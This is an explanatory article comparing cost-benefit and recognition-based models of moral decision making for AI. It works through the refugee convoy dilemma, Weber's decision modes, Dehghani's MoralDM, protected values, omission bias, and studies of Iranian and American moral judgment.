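# Recognition-based models of moral decision making in AI, and how they differ from cost-benefit models

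## Two ways for a machine to reach a moral judgment

A cost-benefit model judges a moral question by valuing the expected outcomes of each option and choosing the option with the highest total. A recognition-based model classifies the situation as a known kind and applies the rule, role or earlier answer that goes with it. Economists and psychologists developed both models to describe human decisions, and computer scientists later built programs that work in similar ways.

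A scenario from a psychology experiment shows the difference. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, asked people to imagine a convoy of food trucks on its way to a refugee camp during a famine in Africa. Nobody can use aircraft. The person in charge learns that a second camp has more refugees and must decide whether to send the convoy there instead. Doing so will save 1,000 people from death, but 100 people in the first camp will die as a result.

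### The convoy as a sum

A cost-benefit model needs a list of options, the possible outcomes of each, a probability for every outcome, and a number for how good that outcome is. The usual way to combine them is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines like this:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

*A* is an act and *O* is the set of possible outcomes. *P_A(o)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent chooses *A*, and *U(o)* is the utility of *o*, a real number that measures how valuable the outcome is. The model calculates the sum for every act and picks the act with the largest sum.

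In the convoy case, the model compares diverting the trucks with leaving them on course. Suppose the modeller counts one unit of utility for each survivor. Diverting the trucks results in 1,000 survivors with probability 1, so its expected utility is 1 × 1,000 = 1,000. Leaving them on course results in 100 survivors with probability 1, so its expected utility is 1 × 100 = 100. The model selects diverting the trucks because that act has the higher expected utility.

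Both probabilities are 1 only because the model makes the closed-world assumption, which is that a scenario states every option, outcome and consideration that matters, with certainty. A real dispatcher can't assume this. Suppose the road to the second camp may be blocked, in which case nobody eats, and the trucks get through with probability *p*. Diverting is now worth 1,000*p*, which beats 100 as long as *p* is above 0.1. But that threshold depends on how the modeller measured utility. If utility were the square root of the number of survivors, more survivors would still always be better, but diverting would win only if *p* were above about 0.32. At *p* = 0.2, the two models rank the outcomes in the same order but send the trucks to different camps. Expected utility depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an example about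 an umbrella and a chance of rain, so whoever builds a cost-benefit model has to defend the size of those differences as well as the ranking.

### The convoy as a familiar kind of case

A recognition-based model might contain a rule against any act that kills innocent people. If it classifies diverting the trucks as such an act, it leaves them on course, possibly without ever comparing 1,000 with 100.

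The model might instead work from an earlier case. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, reprint another of Ritov and Baron's stories, in which a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening the dam for a month each year would save them, but would also change the water level and wipe out 2 species downstream. Suppose the model has stored this story with the answer "keep the dam shut", and recognizes that the convoy story also involves an act that saves many and destroys a few. It then leaves the convoy alone. If the stored answer were "open the dam", it would divert the convoy.

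So the verdict alone does not reveal which kind of model produced it. Changing the numbers is a better probe. If diverting would save only 90 people, a cost-benefit model that counts survivors switches sides and leaves the trucks on course. A model with a flat rule against killing gives one answer at 90, at 1,000 and at a million. (The probe can fail, since a rule may itself mention numbers.)

Most people who read the story follow the flat rule. Dehghani (2009), in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, reports that 63% would not divert the convoy. For many people, human life is a protected value, also called a sacred value, which is one they refuse to trade against other values. Bartels and Medin detect such values by asking directly whether causing a loss is unobjectionable, acceptable for a great enough benefit, or unacceptable however great the benefit. Anyone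 who picks the last answer has a protected value for the thing that would be lost.

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, theorize that these values express absolute rules about actions, not about the actions' consequences. If so, people who hold them should show quantity insensitivity, giving little or no weight to how many people or things an option affects. For example, a person who thinks it wrong to cause deaths may find causing 100 about as wrong as causing 1,000.

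The convoy story also allows for omission bias, a preference for harm that follows from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Calling this preference a bias implies that it is a mistake. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) discuss the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who holds that the difference between acts and omissions has no moral relevance in itself. But someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die would see no error in the same answers.

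### Weber's decision modes

The term "recognition" comes from the psychologist Elke Weber, who proposed in 1998 that people have several qualitatively different ways of making a decision, which she called decision modes. *How Do I Choose Thee?* (Weber, Ames and Blais, 2004) describes them. In the calculation mode, a person breaks each option into its possible outcomes, evaluates them and adds up the result. In the recognition mode, the central activity is classification. Once the person has placed the situation in a category, an if–then rule determines the choice. In the affect mode, the person follows an immediate feeling of attraction or aversion towards an option as a whole. *The impact of institutions on the decision how to decide* (Engel and Weber, 2007) calls these decisions "by the head", "by the book" and "by the heart".

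Recognition comes in three forms. A *rule-based* decision applies an explicit rule to a type of situation. Weber and colleagues give the example of an auditor who never accepts a gift from a client. When offered a bottle of wine, the auditor only has to recognize that it is a gift and that the giver is a client, without weighing up each case.

A *case-based* decision relies on memory of similar situations that the person has solved before. Weber and colleagues associate it with experts such as chess grandmasters and senior financial analysts, and add that law and business schools teach from case studies on the same principle. The expert may be unable to state any rule. A program's counterpart to this memory is a case library, a stored set of situations and their decided answers. The model compares new situations with those in the library.

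In a *role-based* decision, the decision-maker recognizes which social role the situation calls for and follows that role's code of conduct. A doctor stops at a roadside accident, even though it will make her late for an important appointment, because doctors are expected to help the injured.

Engel and Weber also list the information each mode takes from a situation and how the mode processes it. The table follows their list and adds the convoy as an illustration.

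| Mode | What it takes in | What it does | A possible result for the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Attributes and probabilities of the options | Evaluates and compares the options | 1,000 outweighs 100: divert |
| Recognition by rule | Features that trigger a rule | Categorizes explicitly, then applies the rule | Diverting kills people, and killing is forbidden: stay on course |
| Recognition by case | The situation as a whole | Matches it to a remembered one, then applies that answer | It resembles the dam: do whatever was right there |
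| Recognition by role | Features that bear on the decider's social role | Recalls what others expect of someone in that role | A driver delivers to the assigned camp: stay on course |
| Affect | The decider's own state of arousal | Approaches or avoids | Taking food from starving people is repellent: stay on course |

The story leaves out a detail that the row for roles depends on, because Ritov and Baron address the decision to "you" without saying who "you" are. A driver has instructions, while the head of the relief operation may have a duty to send food where the need is greatest, which favors the second camp. A program that decides by role must first be told who is making the decision.

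Weber and colleagues tested whether people really have these modes by studying major decisions in twentieth-century American and Chinese novels, because a narrator usually tells the reader how a character made up her mind. The link between the kind of decision and the mode was strikingly similar in the two countries. Characters in the Chinese novels used all three forms of recognition more often, and used calculation less often once the researchers had controlled for other factors. Using novels avoids the difficulty of measuring how real people decide, but it provides evidence about what novelists and their readers find believable, and only indirect evidence about minds.

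The list of modes has also changed. *Assessing how we decide* develops a 24-item questionnaire on how people say they make decisions and identifies six modes: calculation, affect, habit, social norms, identity and morality. Recognition is no longer a single category, and morality is now a separate mode. Weber's division is still useful for building AI systems, since rules, cases and roles need different data and code, but it shouldn't be treated as a settled account of how the mind works.

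The division helps prevent the common mistake of treating all moral judgments that do not come from calculation as the same. In *Towards a taxonomy of modes of moral decision-making*, Weber and Ancker (2005) raised this objection to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wanted to study moral judgment as a set of heuristics and biases. They argued that people who do not reason from consequences may still be doing qualitatively different things. For example, one program may leave the convoy on course because of a rule, and another because of a precedent (an earlier decided case that settles a new one). Editing the case library can then change only the second program's decision.

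### A procedure is not an ethical theory

The cost-benefit and recognition-based models are methods for making decisions, whereas consequentialism and deontology are theories of what makes acts right. Consequentialism holds that only consequences determine whether an act is right, and deontology holds that some acts are wrong in themselves, whatever good they do. Because a decision method is different from a theory of rightness, the cost-benefit model should not be equated with consequentialism or the recognition-based model with deontology.

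Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, drew this distinction in reply to critics of the view that the right act is always the one with the best results. The critics had pointed to practical difficulties and paradoxes in applying that view to concrete situations. Bales answered that such arguments confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for choosing them. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, describes a reply on which consequentialism advises people to decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, which need not be calculation. Calculating takes time, and people who do it in a hurry make mistakes or bias the estimates in their own favour. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

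A relief agency might program its dispatch system never to redirect a convoy already on the road, because past redirections were based on bad reports and led to more deaths than they prevented. The system would follow this rule without calculating how many lives each option would save, even though the agency's only justification for the rule is such a calculation.

Hooker notes that this arrangement can cause trouble for a consequentialist. Suppose that one day the report about the second camp is accurate. By following the rule, the agency loses 900 more people than it had to. If each act is judged by its own consequences, the agency acted wrongly by using the procedure that the theory recommended. Rule-consequentialists can avoid this problem by judging the act by the rule and the rule by its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* still counts this as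 consequentialism, since the consequences that matter may be those of the act or of something related to it, such as a general rule.

A program's procedure also doesn't determine which moral theory its judgments fit. Expected utility is a way of combining numbers, which need not represent happiness or lives saved. A case library may contain answers that people reached by calculating consequences, and a program that only matches new cases to those answers will then give consequentialist verdicts.

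Dehghani describes his program as switching between "utilitarian" and "deontological" reasoning, and Bartels and Medin likewise use "deontological" for reasoning that focuses on the means rather than the outcome. In these works, the terms describe what a reasoner pays attention to, not why anyone should reason that way.

### Where the name comes from, and what the models are for

Morteza Dehghani brought Weber's term into computer science. His dissertation, at Northwestern University, presents MoralDM, a program that reads a short story in simplified English and picks an option using moral rules and previously solved cases. He calls it "the first computational model of recognition-based moral decision making". He criticized earlier AI models of decision making because most simply maximized utility and none drew on cultural norms and stories or on the shortcuts people are known to use. He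 claims only to be the first to model a mode of human decision making that psychologists had already described, not the first to write a program that stored a moral case or followed a moral rule.

Dehghani gives a scientific and a practical reason for building such a model. To write a working program, researchers must make their theory of moral thinking explicit, and they can then check it against what people do. He also writes that software and robots need to make morally correct judgments as they enter hospitals and armies.

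These purposes need different evidence. A model that explains human judgment succeeds if it gives the answers people give, and ideally if it changes its answer when they would change theirs. In the convoy case, it should leave the trucks on course, as most people do. Counting participants' answers can't settle whether a machine in charge of real food trucks should do the same. If Bennett is right about acts and omissions, a program that faithfully reproduces omission bias is a better model of human psychology but would make worse decisions as a dispatcher. The same distinction applies to cost-benefit models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real choices, but this does not settle whether people should decide by it.

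Some uses fall between these two purposes. Dehghani also has in mind software that deals with people from different cultures, which has to anticipate what they will find unacceptable, whether or not they are right. But he tested MoralDM on stories from psychology experiments and used the participants' choices as the standard. Agreement with those choices supports using the model for the first purpose, but supporting the second would also require an argument that the participants chose well.

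## The human judgments a model has to match

A program meant to explain moral judgment has to match more than the majority verdict, because people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. The 63% who would not divert the convoy may have been upholding a protected value, avoiding action or keeping to the existing plan. Psychologists have tried to separate these reasons by changing one feature of a story at a time and recording which answers change.

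### Asking for a number as well as a verdict

Ritov and Baron asked participants whether they would open the dam to save 20 species of fish, and then asked for the largest number of downstream species they would be willing to wipe out by opening it. Bartels and Medin, who later reused the question, divide the answer by 20 to get a score between 0 and 1. Someone who would accept 10 extinctions scores 0.5, and someone who would accept none scores 0. A person who considers only the number of species should accept up to 19, for a score of 0.95.

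A separate question later identified the participants who held a protected value for fish species. Inferring the value from a refusal to open the dam, and then using it to explain that refusal, would have been circular. Participants with a protected value gave lower thresholds than the others, and Ritov and Baron found the link between protected values and omission bias in three experiments.

Researchers have also found that some people will sacrifice a value more readily to prevent a loss than to secure a gain. A model that compares only final totals can't reproduce this, because saving a threatened species and introducing a new one may leave the same number of species in a river.

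In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca explain such refusals by people's concern about taking part in a transaction. On this account, a dispatcher who won't redirect the trucks objects to being the one who sends them away. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, Baron and Ritov (2009) add that people rarely hold protected values against omissions. Anyone can obey a ban on killing by doing nothing, but a ban on letting anyone die would require people to keep rescuing others without end.

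Baron and Ritov also replicated the correlation between protected values and omission bias, but their point about omissions makes the correlation harder to interpret. If protected values nearly always forbid acts, a person obeying one and a person who merely dislikes acting will both leave the trucks alone.

### Separating a rule from a reluctance to act

Researchers also disagree about how general omission bias is. *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (Baron and Ritov, 2004) reviews several papers that question it. Some suggest that people are sometimes biased towards action instead, and another suggests that researchers have confused omission bias with a preference for whatever is normal. The convoy story has this problem, because leaving the trucks on course is both the omission and the existing plan.

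In 2017, the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model, a statistical method for separating some of these influences. Researchers present four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm forbids acting in two of them and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

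In the original convoy story, a norm forbids acting. To make a version where a norm demands acting, we can imagine that a colleague has already ordered the trucks away from the first camp, and that you can protect the people this order would kill by cancelling it.

The CNI model treats each answer as the end of a short chain. With probability *C*, the person goes by consequences. Otherwise, with probability *N*, the person follows the norm. Someone who does neither stays inactive with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. This gives a different formula for each version of the story:

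| Version | Result of acting | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trucks yourself | 1,000 live, 100 die | *C* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) |
| Divert the trucks yourself | 100 live, 1,000 die | (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) |
| Cancel a colleague's order to divert | 1,000 live, 100 die | *C* + (1−*C*)*N* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) |
| Cancel a colleague's order to divert | 100 live, 1,000 die | (1−*C*)*N* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) |

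Two invented populations show why the extra versions are needed. Both have *C* = 0.2. The first ignores norms (*N* = 0) but strongly prefers inaction (*I* = 0.7875). The second often follows norms (*N* = 0.575) and has no preference between acting and not acting (*I* = 0.5). In the first row of the table, both populations act with probability 0.2 + 0.17 = 0.37, so 63% of each would refuse to divert the convoy. In the last row, 17% of the first population would cancel the colleague's order, compared with 63% of the second. A model fitted only to the original story could match either population, and its predictions for the other would then be badly wrong.

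The CNI model assumes that people consider consequences before norms, which they may not do. The researcher also decides in advance what the norm is. A participant who thinks the important norm is to respect a colleague's decision would leave the order in place, and the model would count this as ignoring the norm or preferring inaction. The three parameters are useful targets for a program's answers, but a good fit doesn't show that either people or the program follow the model's steps.

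### The bomb and the guest

Keeping the number of deaths fixed removes consequences from the comparison. *Throwing a Bomb on a Person* (Waldmann and Dieterich, 2007) describes a bomb in a restaurant that is about to kill nine guests. In one version, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, somebody could throw one guest onto the bomb. Either action kills one guest and saves nine.

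Waldmann and Dieterich call the bomb the agent of harm and the guest the patient. They predicted that people would approve more of acting on the agent than of acting on the patient. To test this, they wrote an agent version and a patient version of each of four stories, about a train, a bomb, a virus and a torpedo. Students at the University of Göttingen read either the four agent versions or the four patient versions and rated whether the person in the story should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). The analysis included 56 students.

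In all four stories, students tended to recommend acting on the agent and advise against acting on the patient. Across the stories, the difference was about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Dehghani reverses this result in his summary of the research, writing that people become more sensitive to outcomes when their action affects the patient. A program using that rule would reverse the students' judgments in the two bomb cases.

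Waldmann and Dieterich attribute the difference to an effect of attention that they call *intervention myopia*. When people think about moving the bomb, they compare where it would go with and without the action, which includes all ten possible victims. When they think about moving the guest, they compare the guest's own two futures, alive or dead, and pay less attention to the other nine people.

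A more familiar explanation is that people object to using somebody as a means. The guest thrown on the bomb is a shield, while the guest on the patio is only in the wrong place. Waldmann and Dieterich tested this in a second experiment with 123 students, each of whom read one version of a story about a train heading for a bus with 10 passengers:

- The train could go onto a side track, where it would hit a bus with 2 passengers. The mean rating for acting was 4.85.
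- The side track loops back to the main line, so the train would still reach the 10 passengers if the bus with 2 passengers did not stop it. The mean rating was 4.74.
- The train stays on the main line, and somebody could push the bus with 2 passengers into its path. The mean rating was 3.73.

In both the loop and pushing versions, the two passengers are a means of saving the ten, yet students rated the two versions very differently. The loop version scored about the same as the plain side-track version. In this experiment, the ratings depended on whether the action moved the train or the passengers.

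A study by Hauser, Young and Cushman found that ratings for a looped-track case fell between those for the other two kinds of case. Waldmann and Dieterich suspect that the wording produced this result, because the study described the victim as a heavy object that would slow the trolley down. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they did not test it by comparing both wordings.

A model that outputs only "act" or "don't act" also can't match the second experiment's main finding, that ratings differed between the versions of the train story. The first experiment found a gap too, but there most people judged against pushing the bus. In the second, even the pushing version's average rating was on the acting side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so the model would have to answer "act" for all three versions.

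### When the form of the question reverses the result

Bartels and Medin got an even less stable result. They gave 74 students the convoy story, the dam story, and one about trading 100 square miles of forest in a national park for 1,000 square miles that a logging company would otherwise cut. Half the students answered in Ritov and Baron's format, giving a verdict and then a threshold. The other half answered a series of questions adapted from Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, who had found no omission bias in decisions about vaccination. For the dam, these students said whether they would open it if doing so killed 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18.

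With Ritov and Baron's question, students who held more of the relevant protected values accepted less harm from acting (correlation −0.57). With the series, students who held more of these values accepted more harm to prevent a larger loss (correlation +0.38). The stories and values were the same in both halves of the experiment.

Bartels and Medin again offer an explanation based on attention. A single question about whether to open the dam draws attention to the difference between causing no harm and causing some. A series of quantities suggests that some trade is expected and draws attention to the balance of losses. People who care most about fish then have the most reason to save as many as possible. The paper compares this to selling an heirloom. An owner may refuse to sell at any price, but one who does decide to sell may insist on the best price out of the same respect for the heirloom.

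This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and Bartels and Medin say they still need independent evidence of the shift in attention. For the convoy, so many students held human life as a protected value that there were few others to compare them with, and the difference was not statistically reliable under either procedure. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes mainly from the dam and the forest.

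Another problem is that Bartels and Medin scored the series by the highest level of harm that a student accepted. Someone who answered "yes" five times got the top score for sensitivity to quantity, although changing the quantity never changed her answer. The paper reports this objection, which Jonathan Baron raised, in a footnote. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people with protected values will accept trade-offs under some conditions than that their answers depend closely on the quantities when they do.

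Seeing two options together can also change how people judge them. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated a decision to harm on its own, their approval depended partly on the moral rules they endorsed. When they evaluated both choices at once, the total harm affected their approval, but the difference between doing harm and allowing it did not. Waldmann and Dieterich kept their agent and patient versions apart because, in pilot research, people who read both noticed the similarity and carried their judgment from one to the other.

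These results mean that the story is only part of the input a model needs. A program given the dam story without the form of the question cannot produce both correlations. The order of testing also matters, because a case-based program that stores its answer to one bomb story may apply it to the next, even though separate groups of human participants would answer the two stories differently.

### The convoy in Iran

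Dehghani gave four of Ritov and Baron's stories to 270 people in Iran, who were either students at the University of Tehran or in their final year of preparing for college. The stories were about the convoy, the dam, the forest, and a government office that could stop supporting a factory with 50 workers and save one with 500. Dehghani used Ritov and Baron's method to find out who held each value sacred.

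| Story | Held the value sacred | What most of those people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy (human life) | 67% | Act (79%) |
| Dam (fish species) | 42% | Act (81%) |
| Forest | 29% | Do not act (89%) |
| Factory (jobs) | 23% | Do not act (85%) |

The answers about the forest and the factory follow Ritov and Baron's pattern, but those about the convoy and the dam contradict it. The 79% can't be compared directly with the earlier 63%, because it covers only the 67% of participants who held life sacred. But even if everyone else had refused, about 53% of all participants would still have diverted the convoy.

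When Dehghani asked for reasons, many participants with protected values said that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified. He interprets this as a distinct way of reasoning, in which a person still treats life as sacred but thinks it is right to sacrifice some lives for others. He later added a rule for this reasoning to his program.

But someone who simply counted lives could give the same reason in the same words. Dehghani's best evidence against that reading is that people who held the forest or the jobs sacred refused trades with the same ten-to-one ratio. He describes the Iranian strategy as sacrificing to save a larger group of living things, but a forest is also alive, and it is not obvious why the principle should cover fish but not trees. Testing the idea would require a story in which counting lives and honoring sacrifice lead to different choices.

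The survey does show that a model can't derive the verdict from the protected value alone. In a cross-cultural study, Lim and Baron found that religion, race and acculturation to Western culture had no effect on how many values people protected or which ones. If the same is true of Iran, the difference lies in what people think a protected value requires of them. Other groups do seem to differ in the values themselves. Dehghani cites research on the Menominee, a Native American people who hold nature sacred in a way that European Americans in the same region do not.

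### Testing whether people judge by familiar stories

If Iranians admire sacrifice, they may have learned to do so from stories. Dehghani set out to test whether people apply such stories to new dilemmas by analogy, as a case-based model would. He first asked 199 Iranians online to list cultural and moral stories. The non-religious, non-political stories they mentioned most often were all about sacrifice, and he chose three of them.

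In the first story, the champion wrestler Pourya Vali overhears the mother of his young opponent praying that her son will win and buy a house with the prize money. He loses the match on purpose. In the second, Hossein Fahmideh, a boy in the Iran–Iraq war, throws himself under an enemy tank with a grenade. In the third, a farmer finds a railway line blocked by a landslide, sets fire to his coat and stands in front of the train to warn the driver.

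Dehghani wrote new dilemmas that differed from these originals in controlled ways, and never showed participants the originals. One version changed only the surface similarity, making Pourya Vali a table tennis player whose opponent needs the money to get married. Another changed only the structural similarity, keeping the wrestling but having the mother want expensive clothes for herself. A third version made both changes. The first two stories also had a fourth version that altered the sacred value. In the wrestling story, for example, it swapped the roles, so that the mother prayed for the champion to keep his title.

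Each participant read one version of a story, said what the main character should do, and then named any story it brought to mind. The participants were 364 Iranians and a control group of 48 Northwestern University students. The students did not know the original stories and read versions with names and sports familiar to them. The table gives the share of participants who chose the sacrifice.

| Story and group | Surface changed | Structure changed | Both changed | Sacred value changed |
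|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler, Iranians | 83% | 65% | 82% | 68% |
| Wrestler, Americans | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Boy soldier, Iranians | 50% | 32% | 45% | 30% |
| Boy soldier, Americans | 33% | 17% | 25% | 22% |
| Farmer, Iranians | 83% | 56% | 47% | not used |
| Farmer, Americans | 46% | 37% | 48% | not used |

If people judge by analogy, changing the sport in a story (its surface) should matter much less than changing the reason for losing (its structure). In all three experiments, Iranians chose the sacrifice significantly more often when only the surface had changed than when only the structure had. The differences among the American groups were not significant. Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues (2009) report two of the experiments in *Analogy and moral decision making* and conclude that access to structurally similar stories distinguished the answers, both between versions and between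 the two cultures.

However, two of the stories don't fit this account, as the third column shows. Changing both surface and structure should have blocked the analogy, but Iranians chose the sacrifice almost as often as when only the surface had changed. Dehghani suggests that these versions reminded people of other Iranian stories that also praise sacrifice. He used the farmer's story in the last experiment because every Iranian child reads the same version in a third-grade textbook, which leaves fewer competing stories. The result of that experiment matched the prediction.

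The comparison with Americans is weaker than it looks. Only about a dozen Americans read each version of the first two stories. In the wrestling story, just 7% chose to lose even in the surface version, so a structural change could hardly lower that number. Changing the structure also changed the merits of the choice. Throwing a match for expensive clothes is less admirable than throwing it for a house, and a farmer who can have the train rerouted has less need to stand in front of it. Participants could respond to these changes without thinking of any earlier story.

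The Iranians' written comparisons are some evidence that they did think of an old story. In the wrestling experiment, 92% of those who listed structural similarities to the old story chose the sacrifice, while 71% of those who listed structural differences chose to win. Even most of those who rejected the sacrifice referred to the story and pointed out how the new case differed. But they answered these questions after choosing, so some may have used the story to justify a decision they had reached in another way.

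A familiar setting also helped remind people of a story, but they were more likely to follow it when the structure matched. In the farmer experiment, 98% of Iranians recalled the original when the new version kept its setting, compared with 88% and 87% when the setting changed. Yet the version that kept the setting produced far fewer sacrifices than the one that changed only the setting. Recall of the wrestling story did not fit this pattern, perhaps because parents tell it in many forms.

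### Patterns to reproduce and patterns in dispute

A model of human moral judgment should reproduce these patterns:

- Most of Ritov and Baron's participants leave the convoy on course, but a substantial minority divert it. A program with one fixed answer can match only the majority.
- When the question asks for a single threshold, people with a protected value accept less harm from acting than people without one.
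- With deaths held equal, people approve more of redirecting a threat than of moving a person into its path.
- Two populations can both hold life sacred and still give opposite majority answers to the convoy story.
- Iranians choose a familiar story's sacrifice more often when a new case changes only the setting than when it changes only the reason for the sacrifice.

The evidence does not yet settle these questions:

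- Do protected values make people insensitive to quantity, or does this depend on the form of the question?
- How much of the refusal to act comes from a rule, how much from a preference for inaction, and how much from a preference for what is normal?
- Do people object to using someone as a means even when the action moves only the threat?
- Did the Iranians who diverted the convoy follow a principle of sacrifice, or did they count lives?
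- Do people reason from a remembered story, or from values that the story taught them long ago? A case library could imitate the first process and a set of rules the second.

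## Whether a cost-benefit model can be adjusted to fit

The cost-benefit model sent the convoy to the second camp because it counted only survivors. Expected utility also allows a modeller to write a dislike of killing into the utility function, and the model will then leave the trucks on course without using any rule, case or role. The modeller can give extra weight to deaths caused by acting, make that weight infinite, or rank the ban on killing ahead of everything else. If such changes worked for every judgment people make, nobody would need a second kind of model to predict those judgments.

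### A heavier weight on deaths caused by acting

Suppose that each death the agent merely allows costs one unit of utility, and each death the agent causes by acting costs *w* units. Leaving the trucks on course costs 1,000, because 1,000 people die in the second camp. Diverting them costs 100*w*. The model refuses to divert when

$$100w > 1{,}000, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w > 10$$

A person with *w* = 2 would divert the convoy and a person with *w* = 15 would not. If 63% of people have a *w* above 10, the model reproduces the split between those who refuse and those who divert. It also fits people who name a threshold. Someone who would wipe out 10 species of fish to save 20, but would not wipe out 11 to save 20, has a *w* for fish between about 1.8 and 2.

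The same weight gives predictions that can be wrong. A person with *w* = 15 should agree to divert once the second camp holds more than 1,500 people. No finite *w* fits someone who refuses however many people the camp holds, because a camp of more than 100*w* people would outweigh whatever weight the modeller picks. Anyone who calls a loss unacceptable however great the benefit is claiming that they would always refuse.

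That claim is sometimes an exaggeration. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes interviews with 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. The students gave the absolute answer 57% of the time. The interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that would make those actions acceptable. They could do so for about half of their absolute answers, but withdrew only about 10% of them. So up to half of the absolute answers may reflect a high but finite weight, while a modeller has no basis for calculating a weight from the rest.

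A single weight also can't distinguish the two restaurant bomb cases, since each act kills one person and so gets the same weight, *w*. To match the students who rated these acts differently, the modeller needs one weight for redirecting a threat and a larger one for moving a person into its path.

The program must then classify the act to work out which weight applies. The same is true in the convoy case. If the program classifies diverting the trucks as killing the people in the first camp, the weight applies. If it classifies the act as choosing whom to help, every death counts as one unit and the model diverts the trucks. The classification determines the result before the program does any arithmetic, so the adjusted model already contains a recognition step.

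The weight should also stay the same when only the form of the question changes. In Bartels and Medin's experiment, people with more protected values accepted less harm under one format and more under the other. A modeller could fit a separate *w* to each format, but *w* would no longer measure how bad a person thinks it is to cause a death.

### Infinite utility

For people who refuse whatever the number is, the modeller can make *w* infinite. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues similarly define a sacred value as one that a community treats as having infinite significance.

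Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Attending to Moral Values*, report Baron and Spranca's argument that someone with infinite utility for a thing should spend all their time, effort and resources on it and neglect everything else. Even devoted parents don't do this. Iliev and colleagues suggest that a parent who treats a child's safety as infinitely valuable still wouldn't break into a closed drugstore for a thermometer to check for a fever.

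A modeller can avoid part of this objection by assigning infinite disutility to killing instead of infinite utility to life, because a person who must never kill doesn't have to spend every hour saving people. But the problem returns when actions carry risk, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Any truck might kill a pedestrian. Even if the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected disutility is infinite, so the dispatcher can't send food to either camp. The model also can't rank the safer of two roads above the other, since both score minus infinity.

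A huge finite weight has nearly the same effect. With *w* at 8 billion, roughly the world's population, the model would rule out killing one person to save everybody else. It would also count a 1 in 10 million chance of killing one person as a cost of 800, and so rule out a convoy that carried that risk but would save 700 people.

Baron and Leshner tested whether people with protected values treat risk this way. They asked 49 people to imagine being government officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the possible harms included deaths from allergy and the extinction of a wild plant. Participants counted as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often participants approved when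 the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Cases without a protected value | Cases with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If the disutility were infinite, every row of the last column would be zero. Participants might have treated tiny probabilities as zero, so Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that also varied the number of harmful events from 1 to 125. The number of events mattered too, and its effect did not differ significantly between protected and other values.

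The design probably exaggerates this sensitivity. The questionnaire didn't let people rate a worse case above a better one, so any change of answer had to go in the sensible direction. A long list of numbers may also make people think they are expected to accept a trade at some point, as Bartels and Medin argued about their own series of questions. But someone whose disutility really is infinite should give the same answer at every number.

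A simple rule fits the wheat results just as badly, because a program that forbids every act with some chance of causing an extinction would also produce a column of zeros. To fit the results, a recognition-based model needs a category such as "acts likely to cause an extinction", and its designer has to decide how probable extinction must be for an act to belong to it.

### Ranking the rule first

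The modeller can avoid infinite numbers by using a *lexical ranking*, which compares options in stages, much as alphabetical order compares words letter by letter. The model first compares how many people each option kills, and compares survivors only to break a tie. Diverting the convoy kills 100 people and staying on course kills nobody, so the model ranks staying on course higher, and would do so even if the second camp held a million people.

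With a *hard constraint*, the model instead deletes every option that breaks the rule and then picks the best of the rest. This gives a different result from a lexical ranking when every option breaks the rule. Suppose a dispatcher must take food from either a camp of 100 people or a camp of 300, and whichever camp loses its food will starve. A lexical ranking chooses to take it from the camp of 100. A hard constraint deletes both options and leaves the dispatcher with no answer.

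A lexical ranking also handles risk badly. Suppose one road carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident and another a 1 in 9 million chance. A lexical ranking of expected deaths selects the first road, even if the second would get food to thousands more people. Two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the number of survivors would hardly ever affect the choice. Baron and Spranca's objection to infinite values therefore applies to lexical rankings as well.

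A designer could tell the program to ignore any risk below 1 in 1,000. The program would then allow a convoy with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone. It would also allow 10,000 such convoys, which together would kill about five people, because the constraint applies to one act at a time. Baron and Leshner point out that, for policies in general, repeating a risky decision often enough turns a probability into a frequency.

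Neither method fits the definition of a cost-benefit model, because neither always chooses the option with the highest total. A hard constraint is a recognition step, which checks whether the act falls under the ban, followed by a cost-benefit step. In the convoy story, the recognition step leaves only one option, so the constraint determines the choice without any calculation, even if someone describes the program as maximizing utility "subject to a constraint".

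### Matching verdicts without matching the procedure

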